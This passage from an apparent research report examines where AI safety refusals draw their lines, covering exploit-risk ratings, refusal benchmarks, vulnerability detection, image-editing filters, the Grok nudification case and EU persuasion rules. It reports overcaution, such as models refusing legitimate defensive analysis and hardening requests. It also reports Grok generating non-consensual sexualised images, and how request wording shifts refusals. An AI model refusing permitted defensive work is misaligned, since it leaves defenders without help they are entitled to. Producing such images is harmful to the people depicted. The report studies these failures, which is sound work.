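where Dₒ is the disagreement among the raters and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. On an ordered scale, a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 counts for more than one between levels 1 and 2. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and chance gives 0.

The experts' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.615 (95% confidence interval 0.560 to 0.665), meaning they disagreed a little under 40% as much as they would have by chance. Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions, which is just above the top of the interval. Two experts who rated the same task chose the same level 52.5% of the time and were within one level 86.8% of the time.

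For most of their results, Saebo and colleagues treat levels 1 and 2 as lower risk and levels 3 and 4 as higher risk. Two experts put a task on the same side of this cutoff in 82.4% of comparisons. Combining three ratings removes some of the noise caused by disagreement, but a classifier trained on one expert's labels would reflect that expert's judgement. The rating website also offered a language model's opinion on request, which could have made the experts' ratings more alike.

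### Does the score predict how much work is left?

To check the ratings, Saebo and colleagues had two open-weight models attempt the same exploit tasks with and without a working proof of concept. Each attempt had a budget of five million tokens.

| Level and model | Exploits without the proof of concept | Exploits with it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Level 3, MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
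| Level 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| Level 4, MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

Both models completed 96% of the exploits with a level 4 proof of concept, but only 71% and 75% with a level 3 one. As expected, the models failed more often where the experts had judged that more work remained. Both models also used far fewer tokens when they had a proof of concept at these levels.

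The gains follow the scale less closely. DeepSeek gained 11 successes at level 4 and 3 at level 3, but MiMo gained 5 at level 4 and 7 at level 3. MiMo had less to gain at level 4 because it could already complete 21 of the 27 exploits without help. A proof of concept that leaves almost no work can still save an attacker little if the attacker's tool could have done the whole job anyway. To estimate how much harm an answer would add, a developer needs to know both how much work remains after the answer and how much the attacker would have faced without it.

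The evidence is more limited at the bottom of the scale, with 12 tasks at level 1 and 13 at level 2. Nine of the level 1 tasks had no known working exploit to confirm that the goal was achievable, and neither model succeeded on any of them. Some of those flaws may be impossible to exploit, no matter how much more work is done. The experiment also measures the work remaining for AI agents, and the ranking could differ for people.

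### Do refusals follow the score?

Saebo and colleagues ran seven closed-weight and three open-weight models once on every request. If refusals depended on how much work remained to turn a proof of concept into an exploit, the models would refuse few proofs of concept at level 1 and many at level 4.

Five of the closed models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol) refused every proof of concept, including the 157 that experts had rated lower-risk. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 6 of the 157 lower-risk requests (3.8%) and 35 of the 273 higher-risk ones (12.8%). This increase of 9.0 percentage points was the largest for any model. Opus 4.8 refused a larger share of the lower-risk requests (93.0%) than of the higher-risk ones (75.8%). The open-weight models each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests.

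The type of flaw might explain Opus 4.8's reversed pattern. In a 50-task subset used for other experiments, all 12 tasks at level 1 came from the Exploit Database and 12 of the 13 at level 4 came from Vulhub. If the whole benchmark is similarly imbalanced, a filter that reacts more strongly to one type of flaw would seem to react to the score.

The benchmark's main measure is refusal quality,

Q = C + R − 1,

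where C is the share of safe requests that a model answers and R is the share of risky requests that it refuses. A model that answers everything scores 0, as does one that refuses everything. A perfect model scores 1.

Consider a fixed policy that answers every analysis request and refuses everything else, without looking at the score. There are 430 + 157 = 587 safe requests, and the policy answers 430 of them. There are 273 + 430 = 703 risky requests, and it refuses them all. So

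Q = 430/587 + 703/703 − 1 ≈ 0.733.

None of the ten models did better than this policy. GPT-6 Astra came closest, at 0.724, because it followed the policy except for refusing five analysis requests (425/587 ≈ 0.724). The best result therefore came from sorting requests by type, regardless of how much work would remain to turn a proof of concept into an exploit.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on where the developer draws the boundary. If the developer forbids all proofs of concept, the fixed policy scores a perfect 1. It scores 430/529, or about 0.81, if the developer permits only level 1, and 0.5 if the developer permits every level. Because the experts disagreed so often, a developer could reasonably prefer the strictest boundary.

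Opus 5.5's results are harder to defend on these grounds. It answered only 37.6% of the safe requests. All the requests it answered were for analysis, and it still refused about half of the analysis requests. An analysis leaves more work to reach an exploit than any proof of concept for the same flaw, and analysis requests are the most useful to a defender. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78.1% of the tasks it answered that the researchers could check, so it was not refusing for lack of ability.

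Models with similar scores can also pose different risks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.555 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.554, but GPT-5.6 Sol refused every risky request, while Opus 4.8 answered some and completed 21.6% of the risky tasks in the automatically checked part of the benchmark.

### Filters that act before there is an output

Of the 5,614 refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded for the closed models, 5,586 (99.5%) came from the providers' content filters or from an automatic switch to another model, rather than from the models themselves. The results are therefore mainly evidence about classifiers.

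For GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals were immediate, before there was a program to judge. A filter that acts this early can only respond to the request and any material supplied with it, so it would have to predict how much work would remain to turn the answer into an exploit.

Other filters acted much later. Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before a refusal, and GPT-5.6 Terra used about 367,000. In 12 cases, one of these two models had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace before the refusal. A filter that acts later has more evidence about the output, but the model may already have produced the forbidden output.

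### Same action, different wording

A user's stated purpose does not change how much work remains to turn a proof of concept into an exploit, but it can change how often a model refuses. Saebo and colleagues added statements of a legitimate purpose to the requests in their 50-task subset and tested five models, three of which hardly changed. Opus 5.5 became stricter, and its rate of answering safe requests fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the statement. GPT-5.6 Terra became more lenient, and its rate of refusing risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%.

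In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found that such statements could count against real defenders. They analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

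The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. The prompts were not matched pairs, so the tasks may have differed as well as the words. The models also refused 21.8% of prompts that included a statement of authorisation, such as being on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to remove the statement but keep the technical request, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The rewrite was meant to keep the action the same, so a large part of the difference probably came from the wording.

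The tasks with the most refusals were not the ones closest to an attack. The models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening, which means tightening a computer's settings against intruders, and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis. They refused no requests to analyse logs.

Campbell and colleagues then tried to predict refusals from the prompts. They measured success by the chance that a predictor ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A predictor that used the prompts' embeddings reached 0.827, while one that used only the attack-related words and statements of authorisation reached 0.572. Refused prompts also tended to be near other refused prompts in the embedding space. Models may therefore refuse whole groups of prompts with similar meanings, and not just prompts that contain particular words. But the collection contains no forbidden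 requests, so we can't tell from it whether the refused prompts were the ones closest to the boundary.

The models in this study date from 2024, and the researchers counted refusals with a program that looked for typical phrases. In a check of 200 answers, the program counted 50% as refusals and human readers counted 35%, so the true refusal rates are probably lower than the reported ones.

### Judging a request by its technical content

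In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue for ignoring a request's stated purpose altogether. They describe two requests for the same action on a company's cloud storage. Three leading models refused the one with an openly malicious introduction and complied with the other. An attacker can easily leave out such an introduction, so a safeguard that depends on it mostly stops people who announce what they are doing.

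Their alternative is to rate the technical content of each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would demonstrate
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users make such requests

The rating for the model's share of an attack is similar to the Task Weaponization Score. It depends on how much work remains rather than how many steps, since some steps are much harder than others. In the researchers' example, the request gets longer as the remaining work decreases. A request to check private code for syntax errors contributes almost nothing to an attack, and a request to check it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. Adding a sentence that asks for exploits makes the contribution "meaningful", and adding another that asks the model to find targets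 and attack them makes it close to complete.

Another pair of requests shows why a policy might depend on more than how much work remains for the attacker. Both ask how to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a particular brand of network device. The experts gave both the same rating for contribution to an attack, but rated the network-device request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users. A policy could therefore permit one and forbid the other, even though they leave the attacker with a similar share of the work.

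Linder and colleagues report only minor disagreement among their experts about how much each request contributes to an attack, but they give no agreement statistic to compare with the 0.615 from CyberDualEval. They had experts label the requests by hand and did not measure how many errors a system using their example policies would make. An attacker could still split an attack into requests that each contribute little, as the student did with the homework tutor's partial answers. A system that ignores purpose also has to treat a hired tester and a criminal alike, unless the developer gives verified users wider access.

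The same request could be harmless in a training laboratory and dangerous in a hospital. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents always refuse offensive work on government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems. In its tests, refusals depended almost entirely on the user's request and not on the system the agent was working in.

### When a patch changes only a few lines

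*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset that contains 5,480 pairs of functions (self-contained pieces of a program) that are close in text but differ in security. Each pair consists of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. The repair may be as small as changing the size of a memory buffer or adding a check. The pairs test whether a model notices a small edit that matters, but they are not pairs of permitted and forbidden outputs, since a policy could allow a model to discuss both versions.

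A model gets a pair right only if it calls the original vulnerable and the repaired version safe. A model that ignores the code and calls any function vulnerable with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. In 2024, GPT-4 got 12.94% of pairs right, compared with 22.70% for random guessing in the same test. It scored below chance because it usually gave both versions the same answer, calling both vulnerable in 54% of pairs and both safe in another 24%.

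Newer models do little better when they see only the function. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven models on 200 PrimeVul pairs, and the models got between 7% and 18% of the pairs right. On a larger collection of 1,000 pairs, 64 of 68 models gave both versions the same answer more often than if they had judged each version independently. Their verdicts mostly followed the text that the two versions share, as one would expect if small distances cause errors.

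The models' internal representations contained more information than their answers. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on those representations to rank the vulnerable version of each pair above the repaired one. It ranked about 76% to 83% of pairs correctly, while the verdicts of six models, scored the same way, ranked 50% to 57% correctly. Ranking two versions is easier than judging each one alone, and part of the classifier's success came from recognising added code. Its median success rate was 55% on pairs where the repair removed code.

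These results also fit the claim that closer pairs are harder to rank, although difference in length is a crude measure of edit distance. A baseline that used only the frequency of terms in the code ranked 64% of pairs correctly when the two versions differed in length by less than 5%, and 85% when they differed by 5% to 20%. The classifier trained on internal representations improved less, from a median of 78% to between 80% and 89%.

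Training a model to separate the versions in its representations is not enough to solve the problem. When Ding and colleagues trained a small model to separate code with different labels this way, its share of correct pairs rose only from 1.60% to 2.30%. They also doubted that a function can always be classed as vulnerable or not on its own, because the answer can depend on how the rest of the program uses it.

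Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, therefore let AI agents search the whole program. With Opus 5.5, their system got 42.0% of 200 PrimeVul pairs right. They give 33.8% as the best earlier result, although *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports 40.00%. The sets of pairs were not identical, so the small lead may not mean much. Some much higher scores are also hard to compare. One system reached 64.4%, but Pinzger and colleagues point out that it used both versions of each test pair and the description of the flaw. *TREAT* (2025) reports 90.8% for GPT-4.1, far above the other results.

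Most of Opus 5.5's errors came from reporting flaws in repaired code. It reported a confirmed flaw in 94% of the vulnerable functions and in 54% of the repaired ones. But many of its reports on repaired code concerned something other than the flaw the developers had fixed. A more lenient rule counts a pair as right if the model correctly explains the flaw in the original version, even without identifying the exact line, and does not report that same flaw in the repaired version. Under this rule, Opus 5.5 got 75.5% of pairs right. So it usually detected what the small edit had changed, even when it still reported a problem in the repaired function.

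Some of those other suspicions may have been correct. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) examined PrimeVul pairs whose two versions were especially similar. Standard code-checking tools found security-relevant problems in about 61% of them. A tool's warning does not prove that an attacker could exploit the problem, but a "safe" label on repaired code may mean only that developers fixed one known flaw.

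### Few edits, much work

Farhad and Dass also measured how similar the PrimeVul pairs are. With embeddings from one code model, the average similarity was 0.9988 out of 1. They then compared the syntax trees, which are diagrams of how the parts of a program fit together. The median similarity was 0.93 for the changed region alone and 0.34 for the whole trees. In one pair, the developers had replaced a function call with a direct comparison. The similarity was 0.96 by embedding, 0.91 by changed region and 0.20 by whole tree. The whole-tree score was so low because that method counted 60 edits, while the changed-region method counted about ten.

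Even an exact count of the edits would be a poor measure of the danger, because the edits often don't touch the dangerous code. Pinzger and colleagues identified the statements that an attacker could exploit in each of their 200 vulnerable functions. In 113 functions (56%), the repair changed none of those statements. Typically, the developers had added a check that runs before the dangerous operation.

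The size of a repair doesn't show how much work an attacker faces either. A one-line repair might fix a flaw that only lets an attacker crash a program, which would put a minimal proof of concept at level 1, or one that lets them run any command they like, which would put it at level 4.

Textual distance and remaining work probably correspond most closely at level 4, where turning a proof of concept into an attack may require only changing a file path or a command. At level 1, the number of characters that must change could be large or small, and most of the work is finding out which ones. Saebo and colleagues did not count the edits between their proofs of concept and working exploits, and no published study appears to have rated the PrimeVul pairs for remaining work, so the strength of the relationship in real code is unknown.

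## Image editing tests and the record of Grok

An AI image editor receives a photograph and an instruction, and either one can determine whether a policy permits the result. The instruction "change the date" is harmless when the photograph shows a birthday invitation but produces a forgery when it shows a parking permit. A filter that checks only the instruction has to treat both requests alike, so it gets at least one wrong. Text-to-image systems have less of this problem because the prompt usually describes most of what the picture will show.

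The photograph also supplies a particular person's face and body, so a short instruction can turn a permitted picture into a sexualised one of the same person. The edited picture needs no further work, whereas many proofs of concept need a lot more engineering before an attacker can use them.

### The visible change and the missing consent

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the EU's AI Act to ban certain systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's consent. The ban does not cover edits to an existing intimate image that neither expose more of the person's body nor change the nature of the sexual activity. The regulation's examples are changing the background, adding a text heading and enhancing the contrast or brightness.

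Measuring edits by pixels would be a poor way to apply this rule. Take a photograph with a million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Brightening the whole picture by 0.05 changes every pixel, for a total change of 50,000. Repainting a region of 40,000 pixels by an average of 0.3 changes 4% of the pixels, for a total change of 12,000. Brightening is the larger edit by both measures, but it exposes nothing. The smaller edit could replace a person's clothes with realistic nudity, or just recolour the wall behind them.

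Whether an edit breaks the rule also depends on its direction. Covering an exposed body changes the same pixels by the same amounts as exposing a covered one, but only exposing the body can break the rule.

Two identical images can fall on opposite sides of the boundary, as two identical persuasive messages can, because an image does not show whether the person in it consented. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the requirement that consent be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and that it cover the particular generation or manipulation. *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* (Yokota, 2026) points out that someone who posts a holiday photograph has therefore not agreed to a sexual version of it.

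A developer can either collect proof of consent separately or refuse these edits for everyone. Under the EU regulation, services that exist to make such images are expected to collect proof. If the developer refuses everyone, a classifier only has to recognise a real person and an increase in exposure, both at least partly visible, but the system also refuses adults who want to edit pictures of themselves. Child sexual abuse material comes under a separate ban with no exception for consent, so the difficulty there is judging age.

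### Nine instructions for every photograph

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image editors take the photograph into account. Its benchmark, EditSafetyBench, contains 660 images in 11 categories, including violence, hate, sexual content and politics. Each category has 30 safe and 30 unsafe images, and half of each group is AI-generated.

The researchers combined every image with the same nine instructions, which gives 5,940 pairs. Three of the instructions are neutral, such as adjusting the brightness or cropping. Three reduce risk, for example by blurring sensitive details. The other three have unsafe intent and ask the system to add harmful content or make it more prominent or persuasive.

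Using identical instructions for safe and unsafe images isolates the effect of the image. If a system blocks an instruction more often for the unsafe images, the wording cannot explain the difference. If each image had its own instruction, the system could refuse because of the image or because of an alarming word in the instruction.

The table shows the share of requests that three of the four systems blocked. Each percentage covers 990 requests.

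| System | Photograph | Neutral instruction | Risk-reducing instruction | Unsafe intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Safe | 10.6% | 11.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini | Unsafe | 24.2% | 20.2% | 87.3% |
| GPT | Safe | 6.8% | 7.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT | Unsafe | 22.4% | 20.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen, through its provider | Safe | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen, through its provider | Unsafe | 12.0% | 11.0% | 12.3% |

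The fourth system, a version of Alibaba's Qwen that the researchers ran on their own computers, blocked nothing. Gemini blocked 87.1% of requests with unsafe intent and GPT blocked 81.6%, averaged over safe and unsafe images.

For Gemini and GPT, the instruction affected blocking much more than the image did. With a neutral instruction, an unsafe image raised the share of blocked requests by about 14 to 16 percentage points. With an unsafe image, changing the instruction from neutral to unsafe in intent raised that share by about 60 points. When the instruction had unsafe intent, the image made almost no difference, which is not a fault in itself because an ideal system would refuse all of those requests.

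GPT blocked every request that used one instruction with unsafe intent but allowed 33% of those that used another, even though OpenAI's moderation tool gave both instructions the same risk score. The researchers suspect that a single word triggered the refusals.

The provider's version of Qwen appears to have a weak filter that reacts mostly to the picture, although Yang and colleagues suggest that it, too, filters mainly by text. In their tests, it blocked 11% to 12% of requests about unsafe images, whatever the instruction said, and only about 2% of requests about safe ones. Nearly half of the blocked requests about unsafe images involved sexual images.

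### Which of these decisions are mistakes

It is debatable whether a system should refuse to brighten an unsafe photograph. Yang and colleagues consider refusal the better response because improving a harmful picture can help it spread, but they acknowledge that the harmful content already exists and the edit may add nothing to it. The EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images does not cover this kind of edit. The low rates of 24.2% and 22.4% show that the photograph has little effect on the systems' responses, but they are not error rates under every policy.

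The risk-reducing instructions are easier to judge. Gemini and GPT each blocked about a fifth of requests to make an unsafe image safer, so they sometimes stopped users from obscuring something harmful.

The benchmark scores whether a system accepts a request, not the picture it returns. A system that accepts may still return a harmless picture, especially because the researchers wrote the instructions without any particular image in mind. For example, if the instruction is to make the unsafe parts stand out more and the image is a landscape, there may be nothing to change.

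The results may also not hold for newer image editors. The researchers tested gemini-2.5-flash-image, gpt-image-1-mini and two versions of Qwen's image editor from late 2025. All four are about a year old or older.

### Sexual images and ordinary photographs

The systems reacted most strongly to sexual images. Over all nine instructions, GPT blocked 85.2% of requests about unsafe sexual images and 39.6% of requests about safe images in the same category. For hate, whether the image was safe made almost no difference. GPT blocked 31.9% of requests about unsafe images and 34.1% of requests about safe ones. The researchers attribute the difference between the categories to the maturity of nudity classifiers, which companies have used for more than a decade, and note that hate depends more on context.

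This strength may not help when someone wants to sexualise an ordinary photograph. The unsafe images in this category are already sexual, so a classifier can recognise them before editing. A photograph of a clothed person contains nothing for the classifier to detect, so the system has to predict the result from the instruction or check the finished picture.

The companies' written policies don't explain the differences between systems either. According to the researchers' survey, OpenAI prohibits the political content in the benchmark and Google's policy doesn't address it. Yet GPT blocked 29.6% of unsafe political image requests, while Gemini blocked 65.2%.

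EditSafetyBench does not measure edit distance. The safe and unsafe images are separate pictures, not edited versions of each other, and the researchers chose the clearest cases of each. On OpenAI's moderation scale, the average score was 0.0009 for the safe images and 0.3255 for the unsafe ones. Closer pairs would probably be harder to tell apart, but the benchmark can't show how much harder.

In a second, more relevant test, the researchers gave Gemini and GPT the same nine instructions with 200 everyday photographs unrelated to the risk categories. Gemini blocked 3.6% of the neutral and risk-reducing requests, and GPT blocked 0.7%. For the safe images in the main benchmark, the corresponding averages from the table are 10.9% and 7.0%. The researchers instead compare the everyday photographs with 14.0% and 11.5%, but those figures include requests to obscure parts of unsafe images. Gemini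 therefore over-refused about 3 times as often on safe images with risky themes as on everyday photographs, and GPT about 10 times as often.

One would expect this if closeness to a boundary causes over-refusals, although closeness here means a shared theme, not a small edit. The everyday photographs also came from a different collection, which could explain part of the gap.

GPT was also more lenient with everyday photographs when the request had unsafe intent, blocking 68.5% of these requests compared with 81.5% for the benchmark's safe images. Gemini blocked 88.8%. Of the combinations tested, an everyday photograph with a harmful instruction is the closest to what happened with Grok.

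### Three million images in 11 days

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into the social network X, which is under the same ownership. X users can ask Grok for a picture by tagging its account in a reply to someone else's post, and the picture it returns is public by default. In December 2025, more and more people used it to digitally undress the people in other users' photographs.

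*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, describes 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. AI Forensics, which investigates algorithms, collected the images without filtering for content. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be under 18, though not all of them were in minimal attire. AI Forensics also found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people.

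The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, produced a larger estimate. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X in 11 days, and classed about 65% as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images. The sampling error is less than one percentage point either way, or about 30,000 images.

The definition affects the total much more than the sampling does. The Center counted photorealistic pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as well as explicit ones. Its estimate of 3 million images is also not a count of victims, because the Center did not examine users' requests. It therefore could not separate edits made without consent from edits that people requested of themselves, or edits of real people's photographs from pictures that Grok generated from text alone.

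The Center also estimated that about 23,000 of the images were sexualised pictures of people who appeared to be children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes this as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. But the Center extrapolated the figure from about 100 such images in its sample, so random error alone could make it about 20% too high or too low. Some of the images may also fall outside the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, which varies between countries.

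### The successive restrictions

On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Verified users' share of the images rose from 22% to virtually all of them. By 13 and 14 January, less than 10% of the images showed people in minimal attire. On 15 January, X announced measures to prevent people from using the Grok account to create intimate images of others.

AI Forensics interprets the decline as a sign that X had added some safeguards. That is plausible, but the users had also changed, and people may have asked for different things once the scandal was in the news. Both percentages are shares of published images, which do not show how many requests the system refused, so neither is a refusal rate or an attack success rate.

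The restrictions on X also left Grok's own website and app able to produce much more explicit material than the account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. xAI had introduced a mode for adult content there in August 2025. AI Forensics reported that Grok could still generate sexualised images of people on 20 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform, although some may have predated the restrictions.

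### Where the boundary was, and whether it held

Simple, direct requests worked on Grok, so users did not need to jailbreak it. Later comparisons report attack success rates for sexual content and other harms, but such a rate means little when the safeguard is missing or set to allow the request.

X's written rules prohibited at least some of the images that Grok was producing, so the written boundary differed from the one the system enforced. X says that its rules apply to AI-generated content, and on 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 28 December, the Grok account had apologised for sexualised images of two young girls and blamed a failure in safeguards, but a chatbot's text is weak evidence of what its developers intended.

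AI Forensics argues that the system worked as intended. Vergnolle argues that the guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, and cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If they are right, the main cause of the failure was a decision about what to enforce, not the difficulty of telling permitted edits from forbidden ones.

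Two pieces of evidence support this explanation. The Gemini and GPT editors in EditSafetyBench blocked more than 80% of requests with unsafe intent, although those requests covered many kinds of harm. The share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire fell by more than four-fifths in about two weeks, which would be surprising if ordinary requests for such images were hard to recognise. Neither result shows how well the new safeguards would hold against someone determined to bypass them.

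The Grok case suggests that a missing safeguard is more harmful when forbidden images take only a small edit to produce. Users needed no skill, only a photograph and a few words, so millions of images could appear before the company acted. The case is weak evidence that small edits cause classification errors or raise jailbreak rates.

### What regulators have decided

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 12 January, and authorities in France and California opened investigations the same month. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that Grok deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law (BNN Bloomberg, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). The commissioner had examined whether the companies obtained valid consent to use people's personal information in deepfakes (Karadeglija, *Privacy commissioner to release results of Grok deepfake investigation*,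 2026). Analysis of the images could not answer that question, because it concerns the companies' procedures.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case on X on 12 January and had not reached a decision by October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom found that some accounts without a completed age check could see pornography on X in certain circumstances, and X corrected this. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to focus on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. A timeline from Digital Policy Alert says that Ofcom ruled in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, and that Ofcom then announced an audit of how Grok behaves on X. The UK has created new offences for making or supplying nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives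 police guidance on the offences.

The European Commission is still investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

The EU's new ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* lists the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep these apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks.

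The ban covers much less than AI Forensics or the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted. It applies only to depictions that reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, so it excludes many of the pictures of people in swimwear, even if nobody consented to them, though other laws may still apply. AI Forensics had argued in January that a narrow focus on explicit content would miss real harm, such as an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. That edit could also be small, and whether it is forbidden depends only on which features the rule names.

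Under the regulation, a company that did not design its system to make such images breaks the ban only if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, even when users try to get around the safeguards in foreseeable ways. The regulation's explanation of this test sets no maximum failure rate. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

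## Persuasion experiments, where the wording may not differ at all

A permitted persuasive message and a forbidden one can be identical, because whether a policy permits a message can depend on who is behind it, who receives it, how many copies go out, and whether readers know that someone is trying to influence them. The text may not show any of this, just as a photograph does not show whether the person in it consented to an edit.

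### What the rules forbid

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans a practice only if it meets four conditions. Someone must market an AI system, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the 2026 amendment on nudification apps did not weaken it, as the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

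In its guidelines on Article 5, the European Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and lets people judge it for themselves. Manipulation is mostly covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses. The guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and authorities have to assess each case individually.

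The Commission's examples show that the treatment of subliminal techniques depends on the circumstances. An app that uses them to teach a foreign language is not manipulative if its users know about them and freely agree to them. A therapeutic chatbot that uses them to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. But a chatbot that uses them to push people into very harmful financial decisions would probably be illegal.

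Accuracy also doesn't determine whether an output is deceptive. The Commission points to EU consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. A chatbot that makes false statements by accident may not count as deceptive, especially if its developer has warned users and added safeguards, and it isn't used in a sensitive setting such as an election.

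Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm.

Developers' own policies also depend on more than the text. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using its services to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities, campaign politically or lobby. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The company will help a person draft a speech they intend to deliver, but it forbids campaign emails and individually tailored messages, even if a human reviews them before they are sent.

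Anthropic's *Usage Policy* concentrates on deception. It forbids users from hiding who is paying for a message meant to influence public opinion, inventing supporters, or spreading content through outlets that only appear independent. The table applies these rules to three hypothetical texts.

| Text | Permitted use | Forbidden use | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for a ballot measure | A supporter delivers it at a meeting | A campaign emails it to 100,000 voters | OpenAI's campaigning restrictions |
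| An article against a new tax | A business group publishes it under its own name | The group publishes it through a network of fake local newspapers | Anthropic's usage policy |
| An offer of expensive, unnecessary insurance | No AI system targets vulnerable people with it | An AI system aims it at older people with reduced cognitive capacity, and heavy losses are likely | Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act |

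The last offer might break consumer law even in its permitted use. In each row, the edit distance between the permitted and forbidden texts is zero, whether measured in characters, words or embeddings, so a classifier that sees only the text gets one of the two uses wrong. This problem is simpler than the one in the theorem about messages that lead an idealised reader to do harm, because even a program with unlimited computing power could not recover a sponsor's identity from text that doesn't contain it.

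Some forbidden messages can be distinguished from permitted ones by their text or by the request that produced them. A filter with access to the correct date can detect a false claim about a voting deadline. Adding a few words that name the sponsor may be enough to make a concealed advertisement permissible. A request for 500 comments from invented residents reveals the deception, even though any one of those comments might look like an honest opinion.

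The boundary can also move while the text stays the same. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) described a ban on using the company's products for political campaigning and lobbying. By April 2026, Anthropic counted requests for campaign content as legitimate in its safety tests. The same leaflet could therefore have been forbidden in 2024 and permitted in 2026.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

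Permitted and forbidden persuasion might still differ in strength or accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) measured both. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

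Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a subset of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

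| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Accuracy of the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | +1.59 | Higher for larger models that had the same later training |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 | 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
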